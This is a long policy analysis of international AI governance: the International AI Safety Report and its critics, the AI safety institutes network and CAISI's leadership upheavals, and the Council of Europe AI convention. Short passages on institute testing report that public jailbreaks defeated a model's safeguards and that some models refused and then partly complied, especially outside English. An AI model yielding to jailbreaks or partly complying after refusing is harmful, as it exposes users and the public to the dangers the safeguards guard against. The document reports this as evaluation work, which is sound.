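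Bengio, the chair, wrote in a note in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) that he had deliberately kept companies out to avoid conflicts of interest. The exclusion was incomplete because Japan had nominated Hiroaki Kitano, a senior executive at Sony. Bengio then invited evidence from companies, reasoning that they drive most advances in AI and do some of the research on its risks. Fourteen companies reviewed the 2025 edition and eighteen reviewed the 2026 edition. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft appear on both lists, OpenAI only on the second, and China's Zhipu only on the first.

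Outsiders cannot tell how the companies' comments changed the report, because the writers incorporate feedback "where appropriate" and there is no public record of who asked for which change. The rules also call for openness about contributors' interests, but the contributor lists give only employers, not investments or grants.

The mandate does not explain why it bans policy recommendations, but the reason is fairly clear. If the report had recommended licensing or limits on open models, every nominating government would have had to defend or disown the advice. The United States and China had only just agreed on a description of the risks. Still, evidence is hard to separate from advice. The interim report concluded that "the precautionary principle implies an urgent need" to seek consensus and spend resources on the risks, which is very general advice. The 2026 edition is more careful.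 It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early or leave people unprotected if they wait, and it does not say which mistake is worse.

### Is it a Track 2 process?

Clifford told MPs that this would be the first "track 2 process across countries" on the state of the science. That label fits the writing group, whose members come mostly from universities, think tanks and nonprofits, but not the panel. The UK government's July 2025 list of members, *International AI Safety Report*, names 31 people. Judging by their job titles, 18 of them worked for a government, a public agency or an intergovernmental body. Kenya, Türkiye and Singapore, for example, nominated officials, and the American nominee was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. Brazil, Chile, China, India and South Korea chose academics, as Clifford had hoped.

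Another task on the same list is to promote the findings in the members' own countries, which is closer to a representative's job than a reviewer's. The British government also commissioned the report, houses the secretariat and owns the copyright.

The panel is better described as Track 1.5, a mix of officials and outside experts, although officials in Track 1.5 talks usually speak for themselves and the panel's members sit as their countries' nominees. Including officials has a practical advantage, since an official who has read two drafts can brief a minister before publication. The drawback is that a government that nominates someone appears to endorse the report, so it can make a political point by leaving the panel.

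### The comparison with the climate panel

The British government said its officials had drawn on the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in writing the rules. Clifford was rightly wary of the analogy.

Nearly every country belongs to the IPCC. Governments nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments selects among them. The authors write chapters that can run to thousands of pages, along with a short summary for policymakers. Delegates then go through the summary and must all accept each sentence. The authors attend and can refuse changes that contradict the chapters.

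This gives the summary unusual weight in negotiations. At the 2023 climate conference in Dubai, governments adopted a text that repeats the IPCC's figures for limiting warming to 1.5°C, which are emissions cuts of 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, compared with 2019. A delegation would have found it awkward to dispute numbers that its own government had already approved.

But line-by-line approval lets governments remove what they dislike. In 2014 they cut charts of emissions by country income group from one summary. The subject was sensitive in talks about who should pay. The process is also slow. The IPCC's sixth round of reports took more than seven years, and that pace would be useless for a technology that changes every few months.

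Bengio's team finished the interim report in six months, and no delegation could delete a chart from it. The drawback is that no government has agreed to its contents. Each publication since October 2025 has stated that the panel gave "technical feedback only". A diplomat can therefore cite the report to a reluctant counterpart as the work of respected scientists, but not as something the counterpart's government has accepted.

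Approval does not guarantee support either. In 2018 the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait stopped a climate conference from "welcoming" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. In January 2026 the United States announced that it was leaving the IPCC.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes an in-between design for a separate United Nations panel. Experts would write the annual report, and an advisory council would review it and could add footnotes. Governments could then put an objection on the record without delaying publication or changing the findings. Bengio's rules already let individual nominees do this, although only Seoighe is known to have done so. The IPCC also publishes its reviewers' comments together with the authors' replies, a practice that would be easy to copy.

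### The editions and the updates between them

| Publication | Date | Experts involved | Who nominated the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First full edition | 29 January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | A smaller writing team | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | A smaller writing team | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
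| Second full edition | 3 February 2026 | More than 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |

The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares and coordinates economic policy. The totals for the interim report and the full editions include panel members and senior advisers as well as writers. About 33 people drafted the 2026 edition.

Bengio introduced the key updates because AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), covers new capabilities and what they mean for the risks. The second, also by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), covers technical safeguards and how companies manage risk.

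When the first full edition came out, the UK government (2025) said it had agreed with the other countries to keep providing the report's secretariat until they settled on a long-term international host. A year later, the secretariat was still in the UK's AI Security Institute.

### The United States withdraws its support

The United States declined to back the final version of the 2026 edition, though American officials had commented on earlier drafts. Bengio confirmed the decision when the report came out. The Department of Commerce, which had supplied the American nominee, did not respond to a request for an explanation.

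The report's subject probably contributed to the Trump administration's decision not to back it. Two weeks later, the administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which, like the report, imposed no duties but largely avoided frontier risks. The decision may also have been part of the administration's withdrawal from many international bodies, including the World Health Organization, which it finished leaving in the same month as its announcement about the IPCC.

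The evidence in the report hardly suffered. Researchers at Harvard, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped write it, and the largest American developers reviewed it. The damage was diplomatic, because most of the companies the report is about are American. China kept its nominee, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The state-run China Daily covered the 2026 edition and quoted Stephen Clare, one of the report's two lead writers, who thought policymakers should first try to understand the "potentially quite wild situation that we're in".

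### Criticism of the risks it covers

Critics have wanted the report to be broader and less gloomy, and Seoighe asked for both. Bengio responded to the call for a broader report. He said in 2024 that the next edition should say more about the environment and unequal access to AI, and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) has a section on each, as well as sections on bias, privacy and copyright.

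The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), reversed this and covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It kept the section on jobs and added one on human autonomy, but dropped bias, the environment, privacy and copyright as separate topics. Bengio's reasons, given in his foreword, were that rigorous analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest and that the United Nations now has its own scientific panel that can cover the wider effects.

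The second reason makes sense as a division of labour. The UN panel has since produced a first report, which informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in the summer of 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. But the narrower scope makes the International AI Safety Report less useful to the governments that had asked for more on access and inclusion. The summits in Paris and New Delhi were trying to win the interest of these same governments.

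### Criticism of the authors

Going by the affiliations in the 2026 edition, only one of the 33 writers, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing, works for an organisation based outside Europe and North America. Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia and many other countries have seats on the panel, but its members only comment on the report.

A related worry is that the same organisations have several roles. Five of the civil society groups that reviewed the 2026 edition also each employed one of its writers: the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, SaferAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Alan Turing Institute. The Centre for the Governance of AI and Epoch AI, which employed another writer, have received grants from Open Philanthropy, the funder whose influence had worried critics before Bletchley. The civil society list also includes NASSCOM, the trade association of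 India's software industry.

The usual defence is that the contributors openly disagree. The interim report and the 2025 edition both state that the experts "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The list of contributors supports this. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who fear that AI could destroy humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author on that argument, is one of the report's writers.

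This is a good reply to the charge that the report represents one school of thought, but a weaker reply to the complaint about geography. The chair's powers also remain a problem, because Bengio has strong public views on the subject and the final say over the text. He has apparently used that power with restraint, since the 2025 edition includes experts who expect slow progress as well as those who expect fast progress. But the rules don't require this restraint, and a different chair could publish a much more one-sided report under them.

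### Criticism of its speed

In November 2023, the MP Aaron Bell asked Clifford whether the report would be "instantly outdated", given how long it takes 28 people to agree. Clifford replied that this was why the next summit would be in six months instead of a year.

Bell's concern was still justified. Work on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced results from its o3 model, which did far better than earlier models on difficult tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio had to add a note at the front, in which he admitted that o3 had made a breakthrough on one test that many experts, himself included, had thought out of reach. He told readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the report's risk assessment.

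The key updates cut the wait from a year to a few months, but each covers only part of the subject. The 2026 edition still had figures that aged quickly, such as its estimate that AI agents could reliably do some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour. Governments can get more recent information from their own testing institutes. A report like this is more useful for questions whose answers change slowly, such as which safeguards have a record of failing and where experts disagree.

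### What governments did with it

The interim report came out just before the Seoul summit, and some of its concerns, such as biological weapons and loss of control, also appear in the summit's ministerial statement. This is weak evidence that the report influenced the statement, because the Bletchley Declaration had already touched on both concerns and British officials were helping to run the summit and the report at the same time.

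The first full edition had almost no visible effect on the outcome of the Paris summit. Ministers from France and the UK had welcomed it in a joint foreword that included the words "safety brings trust!" Less than two weeks later, the leaders praised the Bletchley summit in their statement but did not mention the report that came out of it. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025).

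India's treatment of the 2026 edition is more revealing, because the same minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, publicly praised the report and headed the ministry that prepared the New Delhi declaration. In *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), he praised the report for highlighting model evaluations, "dangerous capability thresholds and 'if-then' safety commitments". The declaration, issued sixteen days later, has no capability thresholds and does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, though the report has a section on each. Vaishnaw evidently knew what the scientists had found. He could endorse the report on his own in a press release, but a declaration needed the consent of dozens of governments, including the one that had just withdrawn its support.

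Governments have also used the report outside the summits. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) presents the findings to the public and names the Australians who contributed. In California, the governor's expert group on frontier AI cited the report in June 2025. Two of the group's lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, have also written for the report. The state's law on safety frameworks refers to the group's recommendations. This indirect link is the closest the report has come to shaping binding rules in the United States.

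The people who produce the report may matter more than its text. Three of the five chairs who drafted the EU's code of practice had a role in the report: Bengio, Marietje Schaake as a senior adviser and Nuria Oliver as Spain's nominee. In June 2026 the EU chose 60 experts for the scientific panel that helps enforce the AI Act. The panel can alert the authorities to a systemic risk and advise on which models fall under the stricter rules. Its members include Maksym Andriushchenko, who led a chapter of the report's 2026 edition, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PIs Sahar & Maksym join EU AI Act* (2026). Another member is Mantas Mazeika, who helped write the first edition, as his employer CAIS (2026) announced. Both men were already established researchers, so the EU might have picked them even if they had not worked on the report.

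Bengio and two members of his secretariat have since helped to write *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the summits that the report was meant to inform. The paper argues that informal structures, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat limit the summits' long-term effect on policy. The report has the same weakness, because governments promised at Bletchley to support it but never promised to discuss its findings or explain why they had set them aside.

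## The network of AI safety institutes: technical officials as representatives

The International AI Safety Report summarises tests that other people have run. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to run their own tests, and in November 2024 ten institutes and offices formed an international network. The officials who attend its meetings test models or manage people who do. They rarely need an outside adviser to explain the technology, but they have very little power to commit their governments.

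### What an institute does

AI safety institutes test advanced models, look for better ways to test them, and advise the rest of the government. In autumn 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They measured how well it could help with biological research, break into computer systems and write software, and compared it with other models. They also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. In the American tests, publicly available jailbreaks worked in most cases. The institutes published their results about four weeks after Anthropic released the model.

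### From Seoul to San Francisco

The leaders who adopted the Seoul Declaration in May 2024 also issued a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science, and their officials followed up in San Francisco on 21 November. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) listed its members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was a member although it had not been part of the Seoul group. Germany and Italy had supported the Seoul statement but did not get seats of their own, and China did not join the network.

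Some members had no institute yet, so the statement also covers "government mandated offices". The members described themselves as technical organisations and agreed to cooperate on research, testing, guidance on interpreting test results, and support for countries with less experience, none of which required a diplomat with full powers.

Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic adviser, directed the American institute. She had negotiated the agreements that let it test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She left in early February 2025, days before the Paris summit, and Vice President Vance's delegation to the summit reportedly included nobody from the institute.

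### Two changes of name

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also gave it new aims abroad, including preventing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and ensuring "US dominance of international AI standards", The Verge reported. CAISI's staff were still technical officials, but they now also had a commercial mandate.

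That December, after a meeting in San Diego, the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) drew attention to the removal of "safety" from the name. American preferences may have played a part, since Lutnick had removed the word from the US institute's name six months earlier. But the British had also removed it from their institute's name, and nobody has published an account of the network's discussion.

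The members have continued to produce guidance under the new name. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* came out of the San Diego meeting. After a later meeting in Seoul, the members released a best-practice document, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces it. Such documents help institutes run tests in comparable ways. Which results are too dangerous is a political question, and the ministers who promised in Seoul to work on shared thresholds have not answered it.

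### A joint test in ten languages

Before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes carried out the network's first joint exercise, a trial run in which they all tested Meta's Llama 3.1. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

Singapore then led a larger exercise on whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. The testers chose two models with public weights, so they did not need a company's permission. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested the models in ten languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Another AI model graded each answer, and human speakers of the language then checked the grades.

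Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, and the models were worst at resisting jailbreaks. The human and automatic graders sometimes disagreed. Some answers began with a refusal and then supplied part of what the user asked for, which made them hard to classify. The testers concluded that translations needed to fit the local culture and that human graders needed clearer instructions.

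These findings matter for any future agreement on thresholds. If governments agreed that models must refuse 95% of dangerous requests, the same model might pass in one country and fail in another because the tests used different languages or graders. A diplomat would probably not think to raise this problem, but the network's officials have already run into it.

### Where the testers come from

Few people could test frontier models in 2023, so the institutes recruited from AI companies and nonprofits. The UK institute, which grew out of Ian Hogarth's taskforce, hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind to lead its research. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. In April 2024 the American institute appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had advised the UK taskforce, as its head of AI safety.

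People also move from the institutes to AI companies. After leaving the American institute, Kelly joined Anthropic, one of the two companies with which she had signed testing agreements.

The United States and Britain both have conflict-of-interest rules for officials. American law makes it a crime for officials to work on a matter that affects their own finances, so a researcher who holds shares in a company normally has to sell them or stay out of decisions about it. US ethics regulations also generally keep new officials away from matters involving an employer they left within the past year if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, though their agency can grant an exception. British civil servants must declare relevant shareholdings to their department, which decides what to do about them. Technical staff's declarations are not normally public, so outsiders have to trust that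 the department handled them properly.

In March 2024, before Christiano's appointment was official, the news site VentureBeat reported that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the institute's parent body, were threatening to resign over it. They feared that his links to effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity. The Commerce Department appointed him anyway. He was one of the few people who had built an organisation to test for dangerous capabilities.

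### Collin Burns's four days at CAISI

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as CAISI's director on Monday 20 April 2026. The Washington Post, citing unnamed people, reported that the White House pushed him out that Thursday. According to an excerpt of the story on Slashdot (2026), White House officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, and some senior figures had not known beforehand that he had been selected.

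Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration. The government had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that Anthropic had also clashed with David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, who still had influence there.

The Commerce Department gave a milder account. An official told The Daily Signal (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026) that Burns had still been "onboarding" when the department decided to go in a different direction, and thanked him for his willingness to serve. This account does not mention the White House or explain why the department changed direction. It is unclear how Burns saw the matter.

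A reasonable objection to appointing him was that he had only just left Anthropic, whose models he would be judging as director. MeriTalk found from his LinkedIn profile that he had worked there since December 2024. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials that spring because it could find security flaws. Under the usual one-year rule, he might have needed an exception to work on Mythos, his most important case.

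But the department could have granted that exception, or given the Anthropic work to a deputy. His employment history was also public, so anyone checking for conflicts would have seen it before his first day. The reports suggest that the White House objected to Anthropic in particular and learned of the appointment too late to stop it quietly. A researcher at another company who was considering joining CAISI would have had good reason to hesitate.

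Chris Fall, the replacement, had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. Before that he ran the Energy Department's Office of Science during the first Trump administration. He knew Washington much better than Burns did and had not come from an AI company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he resigned in July after about three months. It is unclear why. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former engineering dean at Purdue University, became acting head of CAISI in addition to his main job.

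### What CAISI can promise

According to Asia Society, CAISI cannot license a model or block its release, and all its arrangements with companies are voluntary. In May 2026, it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies whose models it tests (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models (Fortune, 2026). That is a lot of access for a body with a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's, but a company can end it.

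Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that more money would not solve the problem, because no law sets out CAISI's responsibilities. Other parts of the government have stronger powers. Export control officials, who work in the same department as CAISI, acted in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Asia Society. CAISI could have advised on such a decision but could not have made it.

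The table sets out what a foreign government might ask of CAISI and who in the United States would have to agree.

| Request | Whose agreement it would take |
|---|---|
| A shared testing method, or a joint test of a model with public weights | CAISI's own leadership |
| A joint test of an unreleased model | The developer |
| Publication of CAISI's results | White House officials, since June 2026 |
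| A delay to a dangerous model's release | The developer, unless another agency has a legal power it can use |
| A treaty duty to test models | The president, or someone else who can bind the state |

The UK institute is not a regulator either. The European Commission is the exception in the network, because the AI Act lets it demand information from companies, evaluate their models and, as a last resort, restrict a model's sale in the EU. Its officials can therefore discuss a test with foreign colleagues and later act on the result.

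### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, summarised its main provisions in *CAISI Letter* (2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA would develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and decide which models it covers. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Companies could voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release.

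A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The reported reason was concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing and sharing its findings inside the government. A White House spokeswoman said only that numerous agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

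Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* also describes signs of a contest over which agencies would lead.

Secrecy makes sense for some of this work. A published threshold for cyber capabilities could reveal what the government's own hackers can do. But the pause also stopped reports that had served the administration's aims. Budd pointed out that CAISI had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, to let CAISI publish as much as possible.

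The government has not become more open since then. It finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government later refused to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement reached after a lawsuit.

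### Closer to the White House

In late September Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, though it is unclear whether the invitation or the removal came first.

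Two former officials told the Associated Press that by early November the centre's staff were reporting informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent head and was not publishing, according to the AP story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

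American testers who can reach the president's advisers are more useful to a foreign government that wants a decision, and any serious talks with China about testing models would need their expertise. But the network depends on its members trusting each other's results, which will be harder if the American results stay secret or reach other institutes only after political officials have reviewed them.

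## The Council of Europe convention: a treaty negotiated by state delegations

National delegations spent almost two years negotiating the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence clause by clause. This was a more traditional process than that of the testing network, whose officials know the models well but can promise very little. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

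The convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It applies to all kinds of AI, including simple systems that screen job applicants or benefit claims. It does not mention frontier models or set any threshold for computing power or capability. But it would impose legal duties on states, which none of the summit declarations did.

### Who negotiated

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence drafted the treaty between June 2022 and March 2024, according to EU Monitor. It took its instructions from the Committee of Ministers, which consists of the member states' foreign ministers or their deputies. The ministers asked for a binding text of general principles that was also "conducive to innovation", according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024).

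Thomas Schneider, the Swiss communications official now helping to prepare the Geneva summit, chaired the committee. He was an experienced negotiator on internet policy and had chaired the committee through which governments advise ICANN, the body that manages internet domain names. As chair of the treaty negotiations, he had to find wording that all the delegations could accept. He and the Council of Europe's secretariat also prepared the early drafts.

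Governments typically chose delegates from their justice, foreign or digital ministries. The UK's justice secretary, Shabana Mahmood, signed the convention in Vilnius, although technology ministers had represented the country at the AI summits.

Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part as observers: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry also took part as observers. No observer had a vote, but the states had far more influence than the civil society and industry representatives. The Council of Europe wanted a treaty with global reach, and the United States could refuse to sign one it disliked.

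### The European Commission's mandate

The European Commission negotiated for the EU, whose 27 members all belong to the Council of Europe. In August 2022, before it had a mandate, the Commission wrote to EU governments telling them to pause their participation in the talks. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* cites the news site Euractiv for this and adds that the EU wanted to finish its own AI Act first.

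The member states gave the Commission its mandate that November. They reasoned that the convention might affect existing or future EU rules, and that a single negotiator could keep the two consistent. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, listed consistency with the AI Act among the EU's aims in early 2023, along with a flexible text based on the level of risk.

This arrangement gave the Commission a lot of weight, since it spoke for more than half of the organisation's members. But it also had to protect the AI Act, which was still changing because EU lawmakers did not reach a political deal on it until December 2023. The Commission's delegation included staff from two specialised EU institutions, the Agency for Fundamental Rights and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which partly made up for the Commission's own limits as a human rights body.

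### The closed drafting group

In late 2022 the committee's leadership put the "working methods" for drafting on the agenda of a meeting on 11–13 January 2023, according to minutes published by the Council of Europe. After that meeting, delegations from states that might sign the treaty did the detailed drafting in a group that excluded the observer organisations. The full committee, which those organisations could still attend, then discussed the results.

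Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for this "to avoid countries' positions becoming public". Its anonymous sources said the committee never formally decided the matter. They said the secretariat recorded the American proposal in the minutes as if the committee had agreed to it, because the secretariat was under pressure from Washington and wanted the United States to sign the treaty.

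Other accounts confirm that the group existed but differ on who was responsible for the exclusion. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit observer, attributes it to "non-member states" in general. In ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), a group of observer organisations blames "the negotiating States". These organisations wrote to Schneider and the secretariat on 4 July 2023 that they deeply regretted the decision, which had also shut out some participants from within the Council of Europe. The claim that the United States requested the exclusion is plausible but rests on Euractiv's reporting, and the other governments at least went along with the exclusion.

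The stated reason is common in diplomacy. Delegates find it easier to drop a demand if no outsider knows they made it, and the governments that wrote the Bletchley Declaration also negotiated in private. However, the Council of Europe had invited these organisations as observers, and its explanatory report describes them as "participating in the negotiations together with States" without mentioning the drafting group. A nonprofit could comment on a draft in the full committee, but it could not hear why a government had rejected its wording or find an ally while the text was still changing.

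The secrecy was also incomplete. Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, published the first draft and a collection of comments on it in January 2023, and the committee itself released later drafts. Outsiders could therefore follow the text, but they had much more trouble finding out which government had asked for a change.

### Would the treaty cover companies?

Private companies build most AI systems, so the most important question was whether the treaty would cover them. The table shows how the clause on this point developed.

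| Stage | Treatment of private companies |
|---|---|
| "Zero draft", 2022 | Rules only for AI operated by the public sector, according to Statewatch |
| American-backed proposal, by June 2023 | Companies left out unless a state chose to include them |
| Draft after the second reading, December 2023 | Still unsettled |
| Committee meeting, January 2024 | Stalemate |
| Final Article 3, agreed in March 2024 | Every party must address the risks from companies but chooses how |

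Several delegations objected to the narrow scope of the zero draft in their comments of September 2022, but the UK did not. UK officials were mainly concerned about unnecessary burdens on companies. They described their comments as "initial official-level views" because the country was between prime ministers and they had no settled political instructions.

By the following summer the United States was campaigning against the wider scope, so it was evidently a real possibility. Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) warned that the American-led push "might make [the treaty] not worth the paper it is written on". On 18 December the Council of Europe (2023) published a draft meant as the basis for the last round of talks, but delegations had kept reservations on every provision.

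The talks stalled in January 2024, when the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). Four of the five were observers without a vote. The EU opposed exempting companies, arguing in a February analysis Politico obtained that it would send "a wrong political message" about human rights in the private sector, as Hi-Network's *US pushes to weaken international human rights treaty* reported. Canada, Japan and the UK still backed the American position when delegates met in Strasbourg in March for the final session, according to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*.

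It is unclear why the Biden administration fought so hard on this point. A likely reason is that Congress had passed no general law on AI, so the government would have struggled to carry out a treaty that regulated companies. But its position was hard to reconcile with its domestic policy. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of Congress, quoted the administration's statement that companies' voluntary commitments were "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The letter urged the administration to have the American delegation promote rules on transparency and discrimination.

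### The compromise in Article 3

The final clause sets different rules for two groups. The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to apply the whole convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, so it covers a company that assesses benefit claims under a government contract.

For all other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It must submit a declaration saying whether it will apply the convention's main duties to companies or take "other appropriate measures". It can change its choice at any time, but may not use it to limit its other human rights obligations.

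Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan. If the bank's country has chosen the first route, the government must apply the convention's principles on matters like discrimination and transparency to the bank. If the country has chosen the second, it might rely on an existing consumer law and some guidance. According to the explanatory report, these measures can be voluntary, so a government could probably cite companies' own promises, such as the Seoul commitments, as part of how it complies with a binding treaty.

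The United States and its allies got most of what they wanted. The EU and the nonprofits got a duty that applies to everyone and a public record of each party's choice, which they can use to criticise a government that does little. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, drawn from national parliaments, regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as quoted in CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

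Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the treaty to be less effective because it exempts most private-sector activity. "Exempts" slightly overstates Article 3, but it may prove accurate in countries that take the second route and have few laws on AI. The difference matters less within Europe, where the European Convention on Human Rights already requires governments to protect people from some abuses by private parties. The United States and Canada have no such treaty obligation to the Council of Europe.

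### What the observers asked for and what survived

Companies, nonprofits and Council of Europe bodies sent written comments on the zero draft. Later, many of the nonprofits combined their demands in open letters. Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and CAIDP were among those that signed one of these letters, ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*. The table compares the final text with some of the nonprofits' aims and with some provisions that reportedly disappeared during the talks.

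| Demand or earlier provision | Final text |
|---|---|
| The same coverage for public bodies and companies | Full duties for public bodies, a choice of measures for companies |
| No blanket exemption for national security | Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, though other international law still applies |
| No blanket exemption for defence | National defence is outside the treaty |
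| Protection of health and the environment | A mention in the preamble, which creates no duty |
| Human oversight of AI | "Adequate transparency and oversight requirements" in Article 8 |
| A comprehensive international monitoring system | Meetings of the parties, and reports that governments write about themselves |

The nonprofits lost on their two main demands, that the treaty cover companies and that it cover security. The EU had supported the first but probably not the second. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* attributes the broad exemptions to the Commission's wish to align the treaty with the AI Act, and describes them as much wider than those in the act.

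The final text was better for the observers on some smaller points. Digital Watch reported during the talks that negotiators had removed the provisions on human oversight and on trust in AI systems, but both ideas appear in the final text in a mild form. It also described an exemption for law enforcement, though according to the explanatory report the treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. The observers' protests may have helped, but nobody outside the drafting group can tell without a record of its discussions.

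CAIDP objected to the exemptions for national security and defence but recognised "the significance of the outcome". Its *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) collects the amendments it had proposed.

The closed group also excluded industry's observers, whereas the drafters of the EU's code of practice held extra workshops for companies. But five governments argued for a narrow treaty, so any company that wanted one still had its position represented. There is no public evidence that companies persuaded those governments to do so.

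Researchers most clearly influenced the treaty's approach to risk assessment. In 2021 the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body for data science and AI, prepared a detailed assessment method for the committee that preceded Schneider's. Under this method, developers would consider the context in which they would use a system, consult the people affected and repeat the assessment as the system changed. All three ideas appear in Article 16. The negotiators kept the method out of the treaty, but Schneider's committee adopted a version of it in November 2024 as non-binding guidance called HUDERIA. Because the guidance was non-binding, the experts could supply much more detail than governments would have accepted as law.

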